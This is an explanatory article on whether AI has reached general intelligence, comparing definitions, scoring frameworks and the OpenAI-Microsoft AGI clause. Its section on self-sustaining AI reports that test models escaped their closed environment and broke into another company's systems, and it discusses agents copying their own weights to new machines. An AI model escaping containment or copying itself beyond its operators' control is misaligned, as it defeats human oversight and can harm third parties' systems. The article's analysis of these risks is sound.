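# Whether AI has reached artificial general intelligence, and how to recognise early signs of self-sustaining AI

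## The claim that AGI has arrived and the two questions it raises

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and how close the match. AGI has been the stated goal of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since its founding. In September 2026 OpenAI's president said that, in his view, the company had achieved AGI. The head of Nvidia, which supplies many of the chips OpenAI uses, made the same claim more bluntly, but many researchers disagreed.

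People often confuse this question with a second one, which is whether AI systems could keep themselves running, copy themselves and grow without people. Answering either question does not answer the other.

### What Brockman and Huang said

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, described it as designed to work directly inside software instead of telling a person what to do next. In a video demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while also searching for food and booking a tennis court.

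At the press briefing, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, made remarks of varying strength about AGI. He expected that in a couple of years people would date the creation of AGI to about this time, and added, "I think it might be about this model." According to Ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, an Israeli news report, he was asked directly whether OpenAI had reached AGI. He replied, "For me personally, I do think we're there", in the English wording that Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* took from The Verge. He also called it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era."

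Brockman's claim was a personal judgement about a period of time, only loosely tied to one model, and not a formal declaration. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in The New Stack in which a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was making a formal declaration. Brockman answered that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did under an agreement with Microsoft, and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's launch materials contain no formal claim either, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said the label might belong to the previous model, to Astra or to the next one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly called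 AGI "a very poorly defined term" only days before Brockman's claim, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, hedged much less, writing on X that "AGI has arrived." *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported the post on 8 September. According to The Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, Huang pointed to four years of progress in OpenAI's models. He also credited the Nvidia hardware on which OpenAI had trained Astra, and said that another 400,000 Nvidia processors were on the way. It was his second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. The two announcements cannot both mark when AGI arrived, unless the meaning of the term changed between them.

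On 10 September the AGI Society, a research body with its own journal and conference series, published a comparison of Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) starts from this observation about the two men: "Neither statement specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold for AGI." This is a serious defect, because without some such standard no observation could show either statement to be wrong. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and one could at least try to assess Astra against that definition. Saying that Astra is obviously not AGI, without naming a standard it fails to meet, is about as uninformative as Huang's statement.

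### Narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence

Narrow AI performs well only at one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. A general system applies its knowledge and reasoning across domains, so nobody has to build a separate machine for each.

The term AGI became popular out of irritation with systems like Deep Blue. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell dates its rise to the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some researchers felt then that their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks such as games and had lost sight of the field's original aim of building broadly capable, humanlike machines. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term, recalls in Musser's *AI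 labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that in the 1990s anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered a nutcase. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, found the term insulting because it divided the field into people doing meaningful work and people supposedly wasting their time on limited goals. Some of that more limited work, including game-playing, later helped advance the whole field. The term was first used to rally researchers around a goal, and it didn't include a way to measure progress.

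The meaning of AGI has changed since then. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics and tell a joke. Greasing the car turned out to be the hard part. Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, a pattern known since 1988 as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell says the common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was clear that robots would keep struggling with physical objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. This change matters a great deal to whether an AI could do without people, because someone still has to maintain the machinery.

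Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence, since they saw no reason why machines should stop at the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". But Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. In Musser's account, he treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, networks trained to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them nearly anything. By that definition, AGI arrived years before Astra. Readers who take AGI to mean superintelligence will find the claim that it has arrived absurd, though they may agree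 with him on all the facts.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik raises a more radical objection. She told Scientific American that general intelligence does not exist, in machines or in people. Different problems call for different abilities, she argues, and these abilities can conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. If she is right, the question "is it AGI?" has no answer, but one can still ask whether a system matches people on a stated list of abilities.

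### Models, agents and harnesses

To understand what "Astra" refers to, it helps to know that a *model* is a trained network, stored as a file of numbers called *weights*. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use, such as a conversation, does not change them.

A model's *context window* is how much it can take in at one time, measured in tokens, which are fragments of text. Astra's window holds about 1.05 million tokens, according to Ynet. The model cannot use anything outside the window unless other software has kept a record and feeds it back in.

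An *agent* is a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. To book the tennis court, the model receives the request and a picture of the screen, and produces an instruction such as a click on the booking site. Other software carries out the click and returns a new picture, and the loop repeats until the agent makes the booking or fails. The *harness* is the software around the model that feeds it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

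The harness can greatly affect how well a model performs. On ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar game-like puzzles, Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another that preserved its reasoning between moves. Business Standard reports that the model was the same in both runs. This raises the question of whether the candidate for AGI is the weights alone or the weights together with the best harness built for them. Brockman regards such matters as details. He told Stratechery that he cares whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and does not mind whether its memory sits in the weights or in a scratchpad of written notes. His interviewer was less sure, and wondered whether continuous learning by the model might be what separates AGI from present systems.

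These parts also matter to the question of persistence, because a file of weights does nothing by itself. Anyone with access to the file can copy it, but for the copy to act, it needs a computer powerful enough to run it, a harness, electricity, and usually somebody who pays the bill. An AI "keeps going" only while all of these remain in place.

### Why neither answer settles the other

Whether a system is general is a question about the range and level of what it can do. Whether it could persist without people is a question about what it depends on. Each can come out either way, which gives four combinations:

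| | Stops when its operators stop supporting it | Keeps running without its operators |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Deep Blue | A computer worm |
| General | An AI with the skills of a good office worker, confined to its developer's data centre | The same AI, if it could also place copies of itself on other computers and keep them running |

The computer worm is the clearest case of persistence without generality. A worm finds a weakness in a machine on a network, copies itself there and repeats the process from that machine. Once it is released, its author doesn't need to do anything more and may be unable to stop it. Yet it would fail every proposed test of general ability. An AI system's ability to spread or evade a shutdown is therefore, on its own, little evidence of how general the system is.

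The worm still relies on people to keep the infected computers powered and repaired. Its kind of survival is *digital persistence*, in which copies keep running without the operators' support, but on existing computers and power that people maintain. If "without people" means more strictly that nobody is left to do that maintenance, the worm moves to the left-hand column of the table, because it would stop when the power stations did. Bacteria suggest that even strict self-maintenance does not take general intelligence, but they carry their own means of repair and reproduction, and no AI system has anything comparable. An AI that passed the strict test, called self-sufficient AI, would have to include the physical industry it needs.

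Even if Brockman is right and Astra is general by any reasonable standard, it would still depend on people to keep running. Fried reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 processors at a site in Texas. Models of this sort run in buildings that technicians maintain, on chips from factories full of workers, with electricity from stations that people operate. Without these people, even the most capable system would stop, perhaps within days. This dependence doesn't make it less intelligent, just as an astronaut is no less intelligent for needing supplies and support from the ground. Most current definitions of AGI require only cognitive work, so a system could meet them in full without being able to replace a failed electrical transformer.

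The bottom right-hand cell, where the answer to both questions is yes, causes most of the worry. No system clearly belongs there yet. The questions are logically separate, but their answers are probably correlated, since broad skills, including software intrusion, would help an AI to get hold of computers and keep them. OpenAI has placed Astra at the "critical" level of its own cybersecurity scale, which means that it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July 2026 the company had also disclosed that models under test had escaped their closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Events like these should raise one's estimate of the chance that a capable AI could persist against its operators' wishes, by an amount that depends on what the models did after they escaped and what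 they would have needed to stay out.

### How to judge such a claim

AGI has to be defined before anyone looks at the scores. Musser describes how the AI field used to respond to each advance by redrawing the boundary between machine and human to keep the two apart, and how the leading laboratories now try to erase it. Either habit lets people choose a definition to fit their conclusion. Fixing the definition in advance guards against this, though people may still disagree about whether it is the right one.

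Next, the test has to concern one identified system in a stated harness, because a result that several systems produce together does not show that any one of them could produce it alone. It is easy to credit one system with another's work. For example, within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous open problem in mathematics. A different and more capable internal model had produced the proof, as AGI Society points out, and Astra had only helped to formalise and verify it.

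The next step is to weigh the evidence, including who is speaking. Huang sells the hardware and Brockman sells the model, so both had reasons to say what they said whether or not it was true. Their statements should therefore count for less than a result that outsiders can check. They could still be right, and Brockman has presumably seen more of Astra than most of its critics.

The same sequence applies to self-sustaining AI, except that in the middle, nobody can run the decisive experiment, which would be to remove the people and see whether the AI keeps going. Researchers have to rely on partial tests, such as whether an agent can copy its weights to a second machine and start them there, and on unplanned incidents. Most of what they find will be *weak signs*, observations that are somewhat more likely if self-sustaining AI is developing than if it is not, but are far from proof. For example,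 an agent that passed the copying test in a laboratory would have shown that it could carry out one necessary step, but only on computers that somebody else had supplied and was paying for.

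## Choosing a definition and seeing what it decides

Nearly all definitions of AGI in use compare machines with people, but they specify different people, different tasks and different shares of those tasks. A system can therefore meet one definition and fail another even when everyone agrees on its scores.

### Definitions that compare machines with people

OpenAI's charter, which dates from 2018 and was still on the company's website in June 2026, defines AGI by three conditions. The systems must be "highly autonomous", and they must "outperform humans", rather than just match them, at "most economically valuable work".

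Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defines AGI as AI that is "at least as good as humans at nearly all of ..." that people do, as quoted in Benjamin Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*. Under this definition, AI only has to match humans, but across a much wider range of tasks than the charter's definition covers. A system might meet the charter's definition by outperforming lawyers, programmers and accountants at their jobs, but it would fail Hinton's if it lacked many everyday abilities that nobody pays for, such as following a film or noticing that a friend is upset.

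Other companies word the definition differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google's version, AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". It also quotes Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who observed that people often take AGI to mean matching human performance "at all tasks".

In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tried to put such definitions on one scale. They rate a system on *performance*, or how well it does a task compared with people, and *generality*, or the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Above the lowest level, they measure performance as a percentile among adults who have the skill, which for written English means literate adults who are fluent in the language.

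| Level | Bar | Example of a narrow system | Example of a general system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of the early 1970s | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2: Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | none yet |
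| 3: Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a grammar checker | none yet |
| 4: Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | none yet |
| 5: Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | none yet; this cell is superintelligence |

The ratings of general systems date from September 2023. Morris and colleagues kept them when they revised the paper in September 2025, a year before Astra, so the table has no rating for it.

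To earn a general rating at a given level, a system must reach that level's threshold on "most" cognitive tasks, and it may do better or worse on the rest. The team thinks "Competent AGI" is closest to what most earlier writers meant by AGI. They place the definition in OpenAI's charter two levels higher, at "Exceptional". That placement is debatable, because "outperform humans" could equally mean outperforming the typical worker, which would put the definition at "Competent". On the team's reading, though, anyone who says Astra meets the charter's definition is claiming 99th-percentile performance across most tasks.

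The framework deliberately ignores how a system gets its results, so a system can reach any level without thinking as people do or being conscious. Its weak point is the second dimension, where a system can only be "narrow" or "general". According to the review *Defining AI Agents* (2026), *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead has five levels of generality, which depend on how many tasks an agent masters and how varied they are. The lack of intermediate levels matters because the dispute over present systems is mostly about whether they are broad enough.

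### A definition that leaves people out

Shane Legg, a member of the *Levels of AGI* team, had earlier helped to write a definition with no human comparison in it. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the many informal definitions in psychology and AI research. They condensed these into one idea, that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned it into a formula:

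$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a job.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
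- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the weighted sum of the agent's results over all environments, is its universal intelligence.

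One of their example environments is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes the guess. An agent earns a high $\Upsilon$ by picking up regularities like this in a great many environments without being told the rules.

The formula gives a sensible result for Deep Blue, a standard example of narrow AI. Deep Blue's $V$ is very high for chess and low everywhere else, and chess is complex enough to have a tiny weight, so Deep Blue's total score is very low. Legg and Hutter show that it would score below a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

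However, this measure cannot be used to determine whether Astra is AGI. No procedure can compute $K$ exactly, so none can compute $\Upsilon$ either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the measure unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. The measure also sets no threshold for AGI. A typical person's score would be an obvious choice, but nobody knows that score. Legg and Hutter suspect that it may not be very high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from the senses.

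*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds two technical objections. Environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine nearly the whole score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The measure also depends on the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that switching between reasonable languages changes $K$ only by a small constant. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on $K$, so a constant of ten bits can change the weight by a factor of about a thousand.

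### What the wording leaves open

Fletcher and Khan point out that, in definitions that mention people, "humans" could mean the best person at each task, a random person, an average, or humanity as a whole. Todd argues for comparing AI with specialists, since employers don't fill most jobs with people chosen at random. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people vary too much and nobody has agreed on the tasks or on what resources each side may use. Resources matter because, as one reader of Todd's essay commented, a mathematician is far more capable with pencil and paper than without, and more capable still with mathematical software. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the people in the comparison may use AI tools; if they may, each new model raises the standard that AI has to meet.

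The choice of tasks is just as open. The charter's restriction to economically valuable work makes measurement easier, but Morris and colleagues object that some tasks associated with intelligence, such as those that call for emotional intelligence, may have no well-defined price. They do not supply their own list of tasks, but say it would have to include *metacognitive* tasks, which involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Other researchers have since proposed a list of ten cognitive abilities. François Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills rather than which skills it already has. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), which builds on the *Levels of AGI* framework, finds that existing efforts still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

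Morris and colleagues say that AGI does not require the ability to do physical tasks. The charter doesn't address this. Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes nursing, cooking and bricklaying. If such work makes up more than half of the total by value, no software confined to a computer could meet the definition. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI means it that way, since the company closed its robotics division in 2021. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims about AI, includes a physical task among the five he proposes as a test, which is to work as a cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

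The charter uses the word "systems", and Legg and Hutter's agent is anything that turns a history into an action, so both definitions allow a model to be judged together with its harness. Some people argue that present models already have the raw intelligence for AGI and lack only the right harness. Todd replies that some of what is missing looks like raw skill, and that a harness nobody has built yet can't make anything AGI today. There must also be a limit on what counts as part of the system, or a company whose employees use laptops would qualify as AGI. The *Levels of AGI* table deals with this by putting Mechanical Turk, which can do almost anything because people do the work, at level 0.

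None of the definitions quoted so far mentions cost. Morris and colleagues hold that showing a system can do the tasks is enough, even if nobody deploys it. By that standard, a system that did a clerk's work at a thousand times the clerk's wage would count. But it would hardly affect the labour market, and Todd's preferred milestone for office work requires a system to cost no more than a skilled person.

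Forecasts can vary widely with such details. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares two answers from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which on RAND's reading also requires economic deployment. News reports might call both of these AGI, though the dates are 69 years apart. That gap doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone, since even small changes in how a question is framed can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

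### One profile, several verdicts

The hardest choice is how to treat a system that does well on some tasks and badly on others. Suppose a hypothetical system is compared with skilled workers on five tasks. It reaches the 95th percentile at writing code, the 90th at legal research, the 80th at translation, the 40th at running a project over several weeks and the 5th at reading engineering drawings. These five tasks are the whole test, and the bar is the median skilled worker.

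| Rule | Result | Pass? |
|---|---|---|
| The average percentile must be at least 50 | 62 | yes |
| Most tasks must reach 50 | 3 of 5 | yes |
| At least 90% of tasks must reach 50 | 3 of 5 | no |
| Virtually all tasks must reach 50 | 3 of 5 | no |
| Most work, weighted by pay, must reach 50, if the two weak tasks earn 60% of the pay | 40% | no |

*Levels of AGI* offers support for both the second and third rules. It defines "Competent AGI" by performance on "most" cognitive tasks, which three out of five satisfies. But when discussing testing, Morris and colleagues expect the required share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%, and they hesitate to set a fixed rule such as 90%. They add that finding tasks that people can typically do and a system can't is a way to show that the system is not AGI at a given level. This invented system is therefore a Competent AGI by the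 paper's definition, but an Emerging one by its discussion of testing.

The average is the most lenient rule because high scores offset low ones. If the three strong scores all rose to 100, the average would rise to 69, even though the system would be no better at engineering drawings. Percentiles are also ranks, and the step from 90 to 95 may represent a much larger or smaller difference in skill than the step from 40 to 45, so it's doubtful whether averaging them means anything. Legg and Hutter's formula avoids the problem with ranks by adding up rewards, but it is also a weighted sum, so success in some environments still offsets failure in others.

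A system's worst score can rise sharply if it is compared with all adults instead of only those who have the relevant skill. Suppose one adult in twenty can read engineering drawings, and the system outperforms 5% of those people and everyone who lacks the skill. It is then at about the 95th percentile of adults in general. The choice of group matters this much only for specialised skills. If the weak task were something almost every adult can do, like arranging for a builder to redo the bathroom, the score would stay near the 5th percentile with either group. Weaknesses at ordinary tasks are therefore stronger evidence against generality than weaknesses at expert ones, at least for anyone who means "human-level" in the everyday sense.

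The right rule depends on what the answer will be used for. An employer who can give the drawings to a colleague and the rest to the system may reasonably care about the share of tasks it does well. If the system has to work alone on jobs that need all five skills, its worst score limits what it can finish, even if its average is 62. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" supports the stricter rule, though the word "most" in the same sentence supports the looser one.

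### When a contract depended on the word

For several years, a large amount of money depended on what AGI meant. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a term in OpenAI and Microsoft's partnership, which began in 2019, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for this purpose. According to documents that The Information reported on in December 2024, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

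Profit is a poor measure of generality. A narrow product could earn that much, and a fully general system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Fletcher and Khan also ask what it would mean for an AI to "generate" a profit, as opposed to a company making money by selling access to it. They add that such a threshold changes both parties' incentives even when the technology stays the same, and may reward delay and vagueness.

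Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could trigger the clause, as TechRadar reported. Under a new agreement that month, an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI, according to OpenAI's announcement. The verdict now mattered less, because Microsoft's licence to models and products ran through 2032 and covered models made after AGI. But Microsoft's exclusive rights still lasted only until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged.

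The clause has almost certainly ended since then. Microsoft and OpenAI amended the agreement again on 27 April 2026, and both published the same terms. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The published terms don't mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, infer from the wording that the clause has ended. Brockman's remark in September that the term AGI no longer had contractual consequences is consistent with that inference.

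If they are right, no panel had to approve what Brockman said, and calling Astra AGI had no consequences for OpenAI under the contract. OpenAI has also made the term less central to its public statements. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles Altman published in April give less weight to a future AGI than the 2018 charter did.

### Whether to give up the term

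Some researchers would rather drop the term "AGI". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes a table of definitions that helps to explain why. Marcus's definition requires flexibility and reliability comparable to human intelligence, while another requires doing every cognitive task better than the smartest humans. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the disagreement won't end as the science matures, because the parties want different things from the word. It draws on the philosopher W. B. Gallie, who described concepts that rival groups keep disputing because each has a stake in its own version.

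This is a good argument for saying what one means by "AGI", but not for dropping the word. "Adult" is also vague and contested, so people name an age when it matters. Some cases are also clear, since no serious definition of AGI includes Deep Blue. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) attributes much of the confusion over whether AGI has arrived to people using different definitions without saying so. Anyone can fix this by adding a clause that states their definition. But Sarma and colleagues find that definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AGI, since people who share a definition and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

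A more constructive reply is to replace the one word with several narrower milestones. Todd recommends this and points to AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, which uses five:

- An *automated coder* can do all of an AGI project's coding and replace its entire software engineering staff.
- A *superhuman AI researcher* can fully automate AI research and development.
- A *superintelligent AI researcher* is ahead of the project's best human researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher.
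- A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best humans by twice the gap between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The automated coder is an improvement on "AGI" because a company could, at least in principle, test for it by taking the engineers off a project and seeing whether the coding continues. Todd suggests a similar test for AI research, which is whether progress would slow more if a laboratory stopped using its AI or if it dismissed all its human researchers. The later milestones are less of an improvement. "Virtually all cognitive tasks" still doesn't specify which tasks or how many. "Twice the gap" requires a scale that measures how far apart people are in ability, whereas percentiles give only their rank order.

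Narrow milestones are useful to people who want to know when AI will speed up its own development, which may happen well before any system is general. A laboratory could have an automated coder that was very bad at teaching or negotiation. Brockman's claim about AGI is partly a claim about breadth, which no coding milestone can confirm or refute. Checking breadth requires a list of abilities, human scores on each, and a decision about how low an AI system's worst score may be.

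## Scoring a system against human cognitive abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its test is based on a list of human mental abilities that psychologists have developed over more than a century. The test scores systems from 0% to 100%, and 100% counts as AGI. The team includes Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the theory behind the test, and Gary Marcus.

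### From intelligence tests to a score for machines

That theory is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who know many words also tend to know many facts, one broad ability may explain both. CHC has three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits. The middle layer contains broad abilities, such as reasoning. The top layer is a single general factor, included because people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on the others. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow this scheme, although some psychologists criticise it.

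Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 points each, and divided each domain's points among narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adapting when a rule changes without warning. The points add up to a total out of 100, which equals the average of the ten domain scores when those are written as percentages.

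Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit, test much of general knowledge, and a top mark in two of the three sciences earns full points for science. The arithmetic test is a public set of school word problems with a pass mark of 95%. The induction test is Raven's Progressive Matrices, a classic intelligence test in which people complete patterns of shapes. The team keeps private versions of it, and a system must reach the 90th percentile of people for full points. Many other abilities have only example tasks, which a grader tries by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to a fixed dataset because developers can train on one, and they accept that two graders may reach different totals.

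Many of the tests are pass or fail, so a near miss can earn nothing. GPT-5 got 0 of the 2 points for visual reasoning, which require a system to exceed 80% on each of five benchmarks, including one on reading clock faces.

### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

The team scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Each domain is out of 10.

| Domain | Example task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
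| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add a number to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the plot of a story from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
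| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer factual questions without inventing anything | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scores at or near the top in knowledge, reading and mathematics, but has no measurable ability to store new memories. None of its 30-point gain over GPT-4 came from long-term memory or speed. The 4 points for retrieval are all for fluency, which means producing many ideas quickly. Both models scored zero for accuracy, which requires a system to give false answers to fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions without searching the web.

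These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and no full scoring of a 2026 model seems to have appeared elsewhere. Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 in an agent harness would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but he doubts that it would reach 100% in every domain. He also suspects that 100% would not be enough for AGI, since some abilities are hard to test. In October 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. These opinions are no substitute for scoring Astra, which anyone with access to it and a few weeks could attempt.

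A score of 100% is also harder to reach than "a well-educated adult" suggests. It requires mastery of everything on the list, including calculus, which many graduates would presumably fail. Hendrycks and colleagues say that it describes a highly proficient person, a level that a college degree alone doesn't guarantee.

### Gaps that context windows and search can hide

GPT-5's memory score was zero, even though it can recall what a user told it ten minutes ago. The earlier conversation is still in its context window, and the model rereads it each time it answers. This framework counts that as working memory. To test storage, the grader has to open a new session, typically after 48 hours' worth of other activity, and ask about a story, face or phone number from the earlier one. The model can't answer because the
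old text is no longer in its context window.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", in which a model's strength compensates for a weakness. A developer can paste an entire codebase into a long context window, and the model will seem to know the project. But processing longer text takes more computation, the model may lose track of what matters in it, and weeks of accumulated work eventually won't fit. Web search similarly compensates for unreliable recall. A model that invents facts when it relies on its weights may answer correctly when it can look them up, but its own recall doesn't improve. Search also can't supply what the model never recorded, such as what a particular user decided last Tuesday.

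It is less clear how to score notes. Many agents write to files and read them back in a later session, which would let them pass several of the storage tests. The rules for these tests forbid external tools, giving internet search as the example, but don't mention a notebook built into the system's own harness. A grader who agreed with Brockman that it doesn't matter where a system keeps its memory would probably give a 2026 agent some of the 10 points that GPT-5 missed, while a stricter grader might give it none. Whether such notes amount to learning is a separate question that needs tests with unfamiliar material.

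### One domain at zero and the choice of average

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that an ordinary average can mislead, because strong domains make up for weak ones. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, which would in effect have amnesia. They recommend publishing the score for each domain along with the total.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten domain scores, is stricter than an ordinary average because a very low score lowers it much more. GPT-5 scores zero in one domain, so its geometric mean is zero, however good the other nine scores are. The table shows what would happen if only its memory storage improved.

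| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% |

A system could move from 0% to 10%, the smallest step the test allows, by recalling one short story after two days. This would barely change the ordinary average but would raise the geometric mean from zero to about 50%. The first change seems too small and the second too large. The last row is more informative because it shows that even with perfect memory, GPT-5 would be far from 100% on either measure.

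Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing a single average by using a whole family of them:

$$M_p = \left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p} \right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score in domain $i$, $n$ is the number of domains, and $p$ controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. With $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it approaches the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the system's lowest domain score. Fourati computes $M_p$ for every $p$ from −1 to 1 and averages the results. By this measure GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. The ordinary average of GPT-5's domain scores is 58%, one point above its published total.

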